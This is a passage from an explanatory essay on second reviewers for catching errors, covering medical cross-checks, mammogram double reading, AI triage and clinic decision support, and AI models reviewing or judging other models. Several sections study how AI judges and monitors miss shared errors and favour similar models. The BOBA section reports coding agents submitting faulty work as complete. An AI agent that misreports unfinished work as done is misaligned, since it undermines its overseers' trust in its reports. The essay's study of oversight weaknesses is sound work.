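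Adverse events affected 54 patients (6.4%) with cross-checking and 90 (10.7%) under usual care. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, so doctors would need to cross-check about 24 patients to prevent one event (1 ÷ 0.043, rounded up).

| | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Fewer events per 1,000 patients | Patients per event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 40% (12% to 59%) | 43 | 24 |
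| Near misses | 47% (15% to 67%) | 27 | 37 |
| Preventable serious events | 29% (−18% to 57%) | 12 | 83 |

Most of the reduction was in near misses. The result for serious events is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small increase in harm.

The check took little time. At nine minutes for seven patients, two doctors need about half an hour to discuss 24 patients, or an hour of working time between them. The actual time was probably longer, because patients who stayed for several hours could come up in more than one session. The 40% reduction is net, because any harmful mistakes caused by a colleague's bad advice would be among the 54 events. It doesn't account for unnecessary tests that did no harm.

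The trial did not separate confident errors from other errors, but it provides some indirect evidence about the confident ones. Doctors under usual care could presumably still consult a colleague when they had doubts, so cross-checking seems to have prevented errors that those consultations did not. Some of these were probably confident errors. Others may have happened because doctors had doubts but were too busy to ask, or forgot to do something.

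It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the colleague's advice. Patients whose cases doctors discussed did not have significantly fewer adverse events than patients whose cases they didn't discuss. The patients they discussed were sicker, which could have hidden a benefit. But doctors may also have worked more carefully because they knew they would soon have to present their cases.

Finally, the colleague heard only the first doctor's account of the patient. Take the man with the torn aorta, whose doctor was sure it was a heart attack. A colleague who heard about his chest pain could ask whether anyone had scanned the aorta. But the colleague couldn't notice any other sign of a tear that the first doctor had never checked for.

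### Two readers for every mammogram

In many European breast cancer screening programmes, two trained readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so the second reader sees the original evidence. Each reader either passes the mammogram as normal or recommends recalling the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the programme can recall the woman, have a third reader decide (*arbitration*) or have the readers discuss the case (*consensus*). Recalling every woman whose readers disagree leads to more false alarms, but arbitration and consensus can overrule a reader who was right.

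*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what the second reader added in part of the Dutch screening programme. Two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's decisions, and the programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged.

| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
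| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |

Another 162 women had *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. A supervising radiologist detected six more cancers by reviewing images that the radiographers had found suspicious. The first readers therefore missed about 250 cancers, and the second readers caught 82 of them, or a third.

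If the second readers had been as good as the first and had missed cancers independently, they would have caught about 178 of the 250. The shortfall means the two readers' misses were strongly correlated. Much of this correlation is unavoidable, because some tumours are invisible on the mammogram or grow after it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that retrospective studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in about 20% to 30% of interval cancers. If the same range applied to the Dutch cases, the second readers caught roughly 60% to 70% of the missed cancers that a reader could reasonably have spotted.

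Finding each extra cancer took about 1,200 second readings and led to six or seven false alarms, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader. The readings were inexpensive. Screening cost €66 per woman in 2014, and less than 10% of that paid for the radiologists, so 1,200 readings would have cost about €4,000 at most, not counting tests for the women recalled.

The extra cancers also tended to be less aggressive. Among invasive tumours, 59% of those found only by the second reader were low-grade, compared with 40% of those found by the first. Finding a tumour early may save a woman's life, but some of these might never have caused trouble. In a study of English screening led by Taylor-Phillips, the second reader alone found 627 of 7,055 cancers (9%), and these were smaller and also likely to be of lower grade.

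In the English study, double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls than single reading, because the arbitrators could dismiss one reader's false alarms. Other programmes have not always had this result. The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimated that, compared with single reading, double reading with consensus or arbitration leads to 37 more cancers found, 48 fewer interval cancers and 443 more false alarms per 100,000 mammograms. The false alarm estimate is uncertain and compatible with no increase. The review also noted that double reading helps more when the readers are less experienced.

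Reading every image twice takes a lot of radiologists' time, so some programmes give a second reading only to selected images. *Improving ACRs*, the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's guide to managing the rate of abnormal results, explains that a second reading tends to increase recalls if the first reading was normal and reduce them if it was abnormal. Given Canada's limited resources, it describes double reading only the cases under consideration for recall as the most realistic option. That would reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a cancer that the first reader confidently passed as normal.

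The second reader's expertise also matters. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies from across radiology. Discrepancies between readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%, and second readings by specialists in the relevant area generally changed many reports. We would expect this if some first readers didn't know enough to interpret the image correctly.

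### Whether the second reader should see the first decision

A second reader who knows the first reader's conclusion may go along with it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, tested for this using data on 1.1 million women screened in England. At some centres the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, while at others the second reader could see it. All the centres used arbitration when the readers disagreed.

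| | Blind second reader | Second reader who could see the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed when the first reader recommended recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Recommended recall when the first reader did not (women's first screening, estimated) | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

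*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds. Here it was about the same with and without blinding.

Second readers who could see the first decision were more likely to go along with a recall. This can undermine arbitration, because a false alarm that both readers support often doesn't reach an arbitrator. After arbitration, centres where second readers couldn't see the first decision had about 220 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women.

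Some of this difference may have other causes, because the centres were not randomly assigned to blind reading. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women at the blind centres, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. But the recall results were similar at six centres that used both methods.

The second row is the important one for finding confident misses. When the first reader had passed an image as normal, second readers who could see that decision were no less likely to object than those who could not. In these data, second readers copied the first reader's decision only when the first reader had flagged a problem.

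By contrast, a Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues describe found higher sensitivity with blind second readers (83%) than with second readers who could see the first decision (76%). With blinding, interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screenings, but false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6%.

This programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so a second reader who copied a recall did not change the outcome. The lower sensitivity without blinding must therefore have come either from second readers deferring to the first reader's all-clears or from some other difference between the two groups. The studies disagree about whether seeing a wrong all-clear makes a second reader more likely to miss the cancer, but neither found that blinding meaningfully lowered sensitivity.

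### An AI score that decides who gets a second reader

Reading every mammogram twice is hard to sustain when radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could choose which images needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

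The radiologists could also see the AI's risk score as they read. For scores of 8 or more, they could turn on the AI's marks around suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, second readers could see the first reader's decision.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier results, and the counts of interval cancers are derived from the published rates.

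| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

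The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because this tests the cases that the AI scored as low risk. Suppose a woman has a small tumour, but the AI gives her mammogram a score of 3. One radiologist sees the low score, reads the image and passes it as normal. With no second reader, no one will discover the mistake unless the tumour is diagnosed later, so a count of cancers found at screening would miss it.

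Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of the AI, in which 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Under the trial's rules, more than half of those interval cancers would have had only one reader.

In the trial, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met their standard. It is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but weak evidence for a reduction.

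The total also doesn't show how many of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group had low scores. If the proportion were the same as in the earlier studies, about 45 would have. The overall rate can therefore be low even when there are a substantial number of cancers that both the AI and the only radiologist to read the image considered unlikely.

The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, yet the total of screening and interval cancers was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 were probably tumours that standard reading would have missed and the next routine screening would have found. Others might never have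 caused symptoms, and some of the difference may be chance.

Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers were clinically important. Most were small invasive tumours, and about half of the extra *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, were high-grade.

MASAI did not measure how confident the radiologists were. Its system resembles confidence-based flagging, except that the score comes from the AI instead of the person whose mistake it might catch. An image that the AI scores 10 goes to a colleague even if the first radiologist is completely sure it is normal. The system is weakest when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake. Showing radiologists the score may make shared mistakes more likely if a low score leads them to read less carefully.

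Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, had an AI read every image independently. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results. Images above a set risk score went to a consensus discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%). With this arrangement, every image still gets a blind second reading, but only one radiologist is needed for the initial reading.

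### An AI that reviews every visit at Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has used AI to review a much wider range of decisions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's first AI reviewer gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that reviews every visit without waiting for a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checks the notes. It then returns one of three signals:

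- Green means that the AI found no problem.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a serious concern, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can still reject the advice. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped with an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

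Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Based on the published figures, about 29% of visits with the tool had diagnostic errors, compared with 35% without it, or one fewer for every 18 visits. The reduction was useful, but about five in six errors remained. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

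The tool interrupted clinicians often. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI group produced an initial red alert, and this fell to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the problems that triggered the alerts. The AI had initially given red alerts for many gaps in patients' medical histories, but Penda found during testing that clinicians might start to ignore the alerts if there were too many, so it made the threshold more lenient. This was probably necessary, but it weakened the check on questions that the clinician hadn't thought to ask. Like the colleagues in CHARMED, the AI had access only to what the first clinician recorded, not to the patient.

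A randomised trial followed in 2025, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

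Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as more appropriate, which may reflect better care or just more complete descriptions of the same care.

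The AI itself cost about four US cents per patient, and the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The review covered only red alerts, so it doesn't measure how many errors received a green signal.

Clinicians followed the alerts' advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these 1,000 decisions justified. Some of the other 716 were probably endorsed errors, in which a clinician read a sound warning and kept the original plan. But 716 is not a count of such errors, because an alert could concern missing information instead of a wrong decision, and a clinician could be wrong to follow bad advice.

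Penda's clinicians decide for themselves whether to accept a review of their own work. In breast screening programmes, by contrast, if the second reader disagrees with the first, the woman is recalled or the case goes to arbitration or a consensus discussion, however sure the first reader is.

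## A second AI model as the reviewer

A second AI model can review every answer for a small fraction of what a doctor or programmer would cost. But the reviewer may make the same mistake as the author and so confirm it. The share of the author's errors that get through is the product of two numbers:

share confirmed = P(reviewer wrong | author wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

Suppose an author model and a reviewer model each answer the same 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 100 wrong. The reviewer doesn't see the author's answers, and a person checks every question on which the two disagree. If the models err independently, the reviewer will be wrong on about 10 of the author's 100 errors. It will choose the same one of the three wrong options about a third of the time, so the person won't see about 3 of the errors. If the models' errors are correlated, and the reviewer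 is wrong on, say, 50 of the 100 and chooses the same wrong option 60% of the time, the person won't see 30 of them.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Author's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer also wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Errors confirmed | 3 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 97 | 70 |
| False alarms | 90 | 50 |

Correlation also reduces false alarms, because more of the reviewer's 100 mistakes fall on questions the author also got wrong. The person checks 120 disagreements instead of 187, so the correlated pair may look like the better system to anyone who doesn't know how many errors the reviewer confirms.

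### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second of the two numbers. The study used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam-style questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, it counted how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

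When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Every question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two models with nothing else in common will give the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both are wrong. The reviewer will miss a shared error whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A reviewer with different training may not help much if the question itself is misleading.

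Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models matched most often. On Helm, the published coefficients imply a match rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate rises to about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, sharing a company adds 7, and sharing a base architecture adds 8.

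Models from different companies can also be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Kim and colleagues suggest that more accurate models match more often because newer models may be converging, even when they differ on the surface. Better models may also make fewer haphazard mistakes, so more of their remaining errors would be on questions with a tempting wrong option. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because two good models will tend to agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, those questions could account for 5% of a model's apparent errors if it has 400 of them, but 20% if it has 100.

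The leaderboard data contain no measure of confidence, so the closest evidence on confident errors is Tan and colleagues' finding that a Llama model seldom repeated a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. This finding is encouraging and covers both factors in the formula, but it comes from questions without answer options, where two models that are both wrong can give many more different answers.

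### When one model grades another

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, using one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

A small error in a model's score can hide many mistakes that the judge approved. Suppose a judge with 90% accuracy grades a model with 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions. The judge is wrong on 80 of the model's 300 errors, and in 48 of those cases it has the same wrong answer as the model, so it approves the error. It also rejects 20 right answers. The model's score is then 72.8%, only 2.8 points too high.

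In practice, a judge usually reads an answer and gives a verdict on it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges of this kind favour models that resemble them. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers developed a similarity measure called CAPA that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

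Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. For the two models in the first example, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.813. The correlated pair agree on 880 of the 1,000 questions (850 right and 30 wrong), which gives a κ of about 0.36 if each model puts all its probability on its chosen answer.

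Nine AI judges graded the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the better model, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen. If the smaller Qwen was as accurate in its written answers as on multiple choice, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

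The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Much of this reflects accuracy, since the better models both deserved higher scores and resembled the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors. Their analysis covered more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

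### Panels of several models

If one reviewer shares too many errors with the author, an operator might add more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel gains from this. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection on which Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma's self-checking. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

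effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

Using models from different families helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46.

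The panel can still flag errors if a person reviews every split vote. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Majority right | Majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 290 | 29 | 319 |
| Split | 430 | 251 | 681 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Reviewing the split votes would catch 90% of the panel's errors, but the person would have to read two thirds of the material. About one in eleven unanimous verdicts would still be wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

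Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Forecasting research suggests that a second model is a less reliable check. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.77. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1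 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

But this measure gives high correlations even for unrelated forecasts, because every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome. If two people forecast the same coin tosses by each picking probabilities at random between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. A figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes, and it isn't clear that the human figures use the same measure. The study's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

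### Mixed teams on medical cases

The best argument for a second model comes partly from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Doctors, mostly specialists, rated how much harm would result from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug.

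In one experiment, one model wrote a plan and one or two others reviewed and revised it to reduce harm. The researchers scored each final plan for safety from 0 to 100, and severe errors lowered the score the most. The best single model scored 69.5. On average, the five best three-model teams scored 8 points higher than the five best single models and 5 points higher than the five best two-model teams.

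Comparing the best five of each kind probably exaggerates the gain, because the researchers tried many more teams than single models, which gave the teams more chances to do well by luck. A separate analysis of three-model teams, which avoids this problem, implies that replacing three copies of one model with three models from different companies is associated with an improvement of about 10 points. Some of that improvement may come from mixed teams being more likely to include at least one strong model, rather than from their models having different blind spots.

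The best team started with Llama 4 Scout, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA 1.0, a system that consults a clinical knowledge base. LiSA, the final reviewer, therefore had information that the first model may have lacked. Omissions made up 77% of the severe errors by single models, and a reviewer that identifies a missing test can add it without refuting anything in the plan. Wu and colleagues scored only the final plans, not the reviewers' individual corrections, so we don't know how many errors the reviewers caught or how confident the first model was in them.

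A doctor may differ from a model more than another model does. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared the diagnoses of doctors and five models on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed up to five possible diagnoses per case and left out the right one in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In the cases a model missed, a single doctor named the right diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five did so 55% to 65%.

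The model that missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases would miss 340 diagnoses in 1,000 cases. A single doctor would supply at least 100 of those, and a group of five doctors would supply at least 187. The single doctor could do this despite being less accurate overall than most of the models. When a model and a doctor both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did.

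To catch an error, someone has to supply the right diagnosis and someone has to recognise it among the wrong ones. Zöller and colleagues combined the lists with a formula that gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. Adding one doctor to any of the models improved the combined list. But the models were GPT-4 and others of its time, and the gain was smallest for the best of them. Today's models miss fewer diagnoses, and this study doesn't show whether a doctor would still supply a third of the ones they miss.

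The researchers suggest saving doctors' time by asking for a second opinion only when the first doctor disagrees with a group of models or has low confidence. A second doctor would then not review cases in which a confident first doctor and the models agree on the wrong diagnosis.

### Reviewing code

Developers often have one model write code and another review it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming problems with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. The reviewer, which could not run the code, read the problem and the draft, then returned either the same program or a corrected one.

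| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that worked | Fixed | Broken | Worked after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 faulty drafts, but Codex fixed 21 of them itself, so most of the benefit came from having a second look. Claude working alone also solved slightly more problems than Claude reviewing Codex, at about half the cost. These results support using the stronger model, but they don't show that a mixed pair is better than that model alone. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it made them worse overall, fixing 3 of the 10 faulty ones and breaking 13 good ones.

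Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more support for mixing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 documents and pieces of code, and apparently also planted 150 errors in them afterward. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

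If the two reviewers in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. False alarms were common. Roughly 70% of each reviewer's findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real faults. The evidence is also fragile, because Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, the main comparison uses the best of them, and Song did not check by hand whether the software matched findings to errors correctly. Song also tested planted errors rather than mistakes that the author model made and stood by.

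A test with more realistic errors gave much worse results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied ten current coding agents, which are models that edit a project, run tests and report when they have finished. The study collected 109 faulty pieces of work from each agent and paired each piece with the agent's own correct solution to the same request. The agents had submitted all the faulty work as complete, often after it passed their own tests, so these errors were close to endorsed errors.

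All ten models then reviewed the 2,180 pieces of work and could write and run tests. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty work. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Every reviewer rejected faulty work at most 15 percentage points more often than correct work. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

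Claude's success with Codex's drafts is compatible with this failure. Those drafts came straight from Codex, so they still contained mistakes that a second look could find. The coding agents, by contrast, had already tested their work and fixed the faults they noticed, and the remaining faults were hard for any model to see. It may also have been unfair to expect a reviewer to find some of them, because models wrote the instructions from hidden tests and no human has reviewed those instructions.

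The agents could repair many of these errors once they knew something was wrong. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed, a message based on the hidden tests. The agents then repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. The false alarms the researchers tried also did little harm, since about 98% of the needless repair rounds left correct work intact.

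*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that on reasoning problems, a reviewer from another model family often helps more than one from the same family or the model that wrote the solution. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, which made them too lenient with related models.

The instructions to the reviewer can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for steps that the researchers had removed from chains of reasoning. They detected 31% of the omissions when given a general request to check the reasoning. When the prompt described the types of error to look for, they detected 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models also flagged half of the sound chains.

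## Checklists of possible diagnoses

A prompt that describes the types of error to look for, as in *Critical or Compliant?*, is a kind of checklist for the reviewer. Doctors have tried for years to reduce diagnostic errors with checklists, with mixed results that depend partly on what the lists contain.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes two kinds of diagnostic checklist. A *process-focused* or general checklist has items that apply to any patient, such as "what else can it be?" A *content-specific* checklist contains medical knowledge, such as the diseases that can cause a symptom or the features to examine on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A general checklist would prompt the doctor of the man with the torn aorta to consider other causes of chest pain, and a content-specific one could list a torn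 aorta among them.

### The Berlin experiment

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. After watching a 30-second video of the patient, the student could order any of 30 tests, such as an ECG or a chest X-ray, and had to interpret the results. The student then typed a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

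The researchers randomly divided the students into three main groups. Thirty students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 were asked to list every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The other 29 were asked to do the same, but also received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, with a warning that the right one might not be on it.

The list came in two versions. One included the right diagnosis for only the first three patients, and the other for only the last three. Each patient therefore appeared with both a complete and an incomplete list, so differences in difficulty between patients should roughly cancel out.

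| | No help | Prompt only | List without the right diagnosis | List with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Average confidence when wrong (estimate) | 54 | 56 | 64 | 70 |
| Minutes per patient | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

Only the list that included the right diagnosis had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Adjusted for case difficulty, the gain was 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). The list that omitted the right diagnosis lowered accuracy by 3 points, but the interval runs from a 15-point fall to a 9-point rise, so the experiment doesn't establish that an incomplete list does harm. The 4-point gain from the prompt could also easily be due to chance.

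Both kinds of list raised confidence by about 10 points, and both increases were significant. The students were generally more confident when they were right, but the analysis adjusted for this, so better accuracy doesn't explain the increase. The prompt alone raised confidence by 6 points, which was not significant.

The third row of the table combines the published averages with the average gap between each student's confidence in right and wrong diagnoses. These gaps did not differ significantly between the groups. The figure of 70 is especially uncertain because only 17 students had both right and wrong answers with a complete list. But the estimates suggest that the lists raised confidence in wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. The students couldn't check their diagnoses afterwards, so we don't know how many of the wrong ones were endorsed errors.

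### Why a list can add certainty without accuracy

Kämmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which receiving advice generally made people more confident. A list may also make a search feel more thorough than it was. A student who considers 17 diagnoses and rejects 16 will still be wrong if the right one is not on the list. And a list makes the task more like a multiple-choice question, in which an answer can look good mainly because the other options look worse. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

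The students' notes show how often they thought of the right diagnosis at all:

| | Wrote down the right diagnosis | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 69% | 53% |
| List without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% |
| List with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% |

With the incomplete list, students failed to think of the right diagnosis in about a third of cases. In nearly a quarter of cases, they apparently wrote it down but chose another. A more complete list could help with the first problem, but the second is an error of judgment, since the student had already considered the right diagnosis.

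The experiment is also evidence in the dispute about missing knowledge. The list contained only the names of diseases, yet students were 26 percentage points more accurate when it included the right diagnosis than when they had no help. They therefore seem to have known enough to recognise the right diagnosis in about half of the cases they would otherwise have got wrong. When prompted to search their own memories, students came up with about four diagnoses per patient, roughly as many as people in earlier studies had considered without a prompt.

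Because no practical list can include every disease, Kämmer and colleagues question whether such lists help overall. But if the accuracies in their experiment held elsewhere, a list would be better than no help as long as it contained the right diagnosis for more than about 19% of patients. A list that did so for 90% of 1,000 patients would reduce the number of errors from 510 to about 280.

About 57 of those remaining errors would involve a disease missing from the list. The list would have made the first doctor more confident, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence diagnoses to a second doctor would be less likely to catch these errors. A real list would also tend to omit rare diseases, which doctors are already more likely to miss. The Berlin cases were typical presentations of common emergencies, and experienced doctors might gain less from seeing those conditions listed.

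### Verifying a first reading

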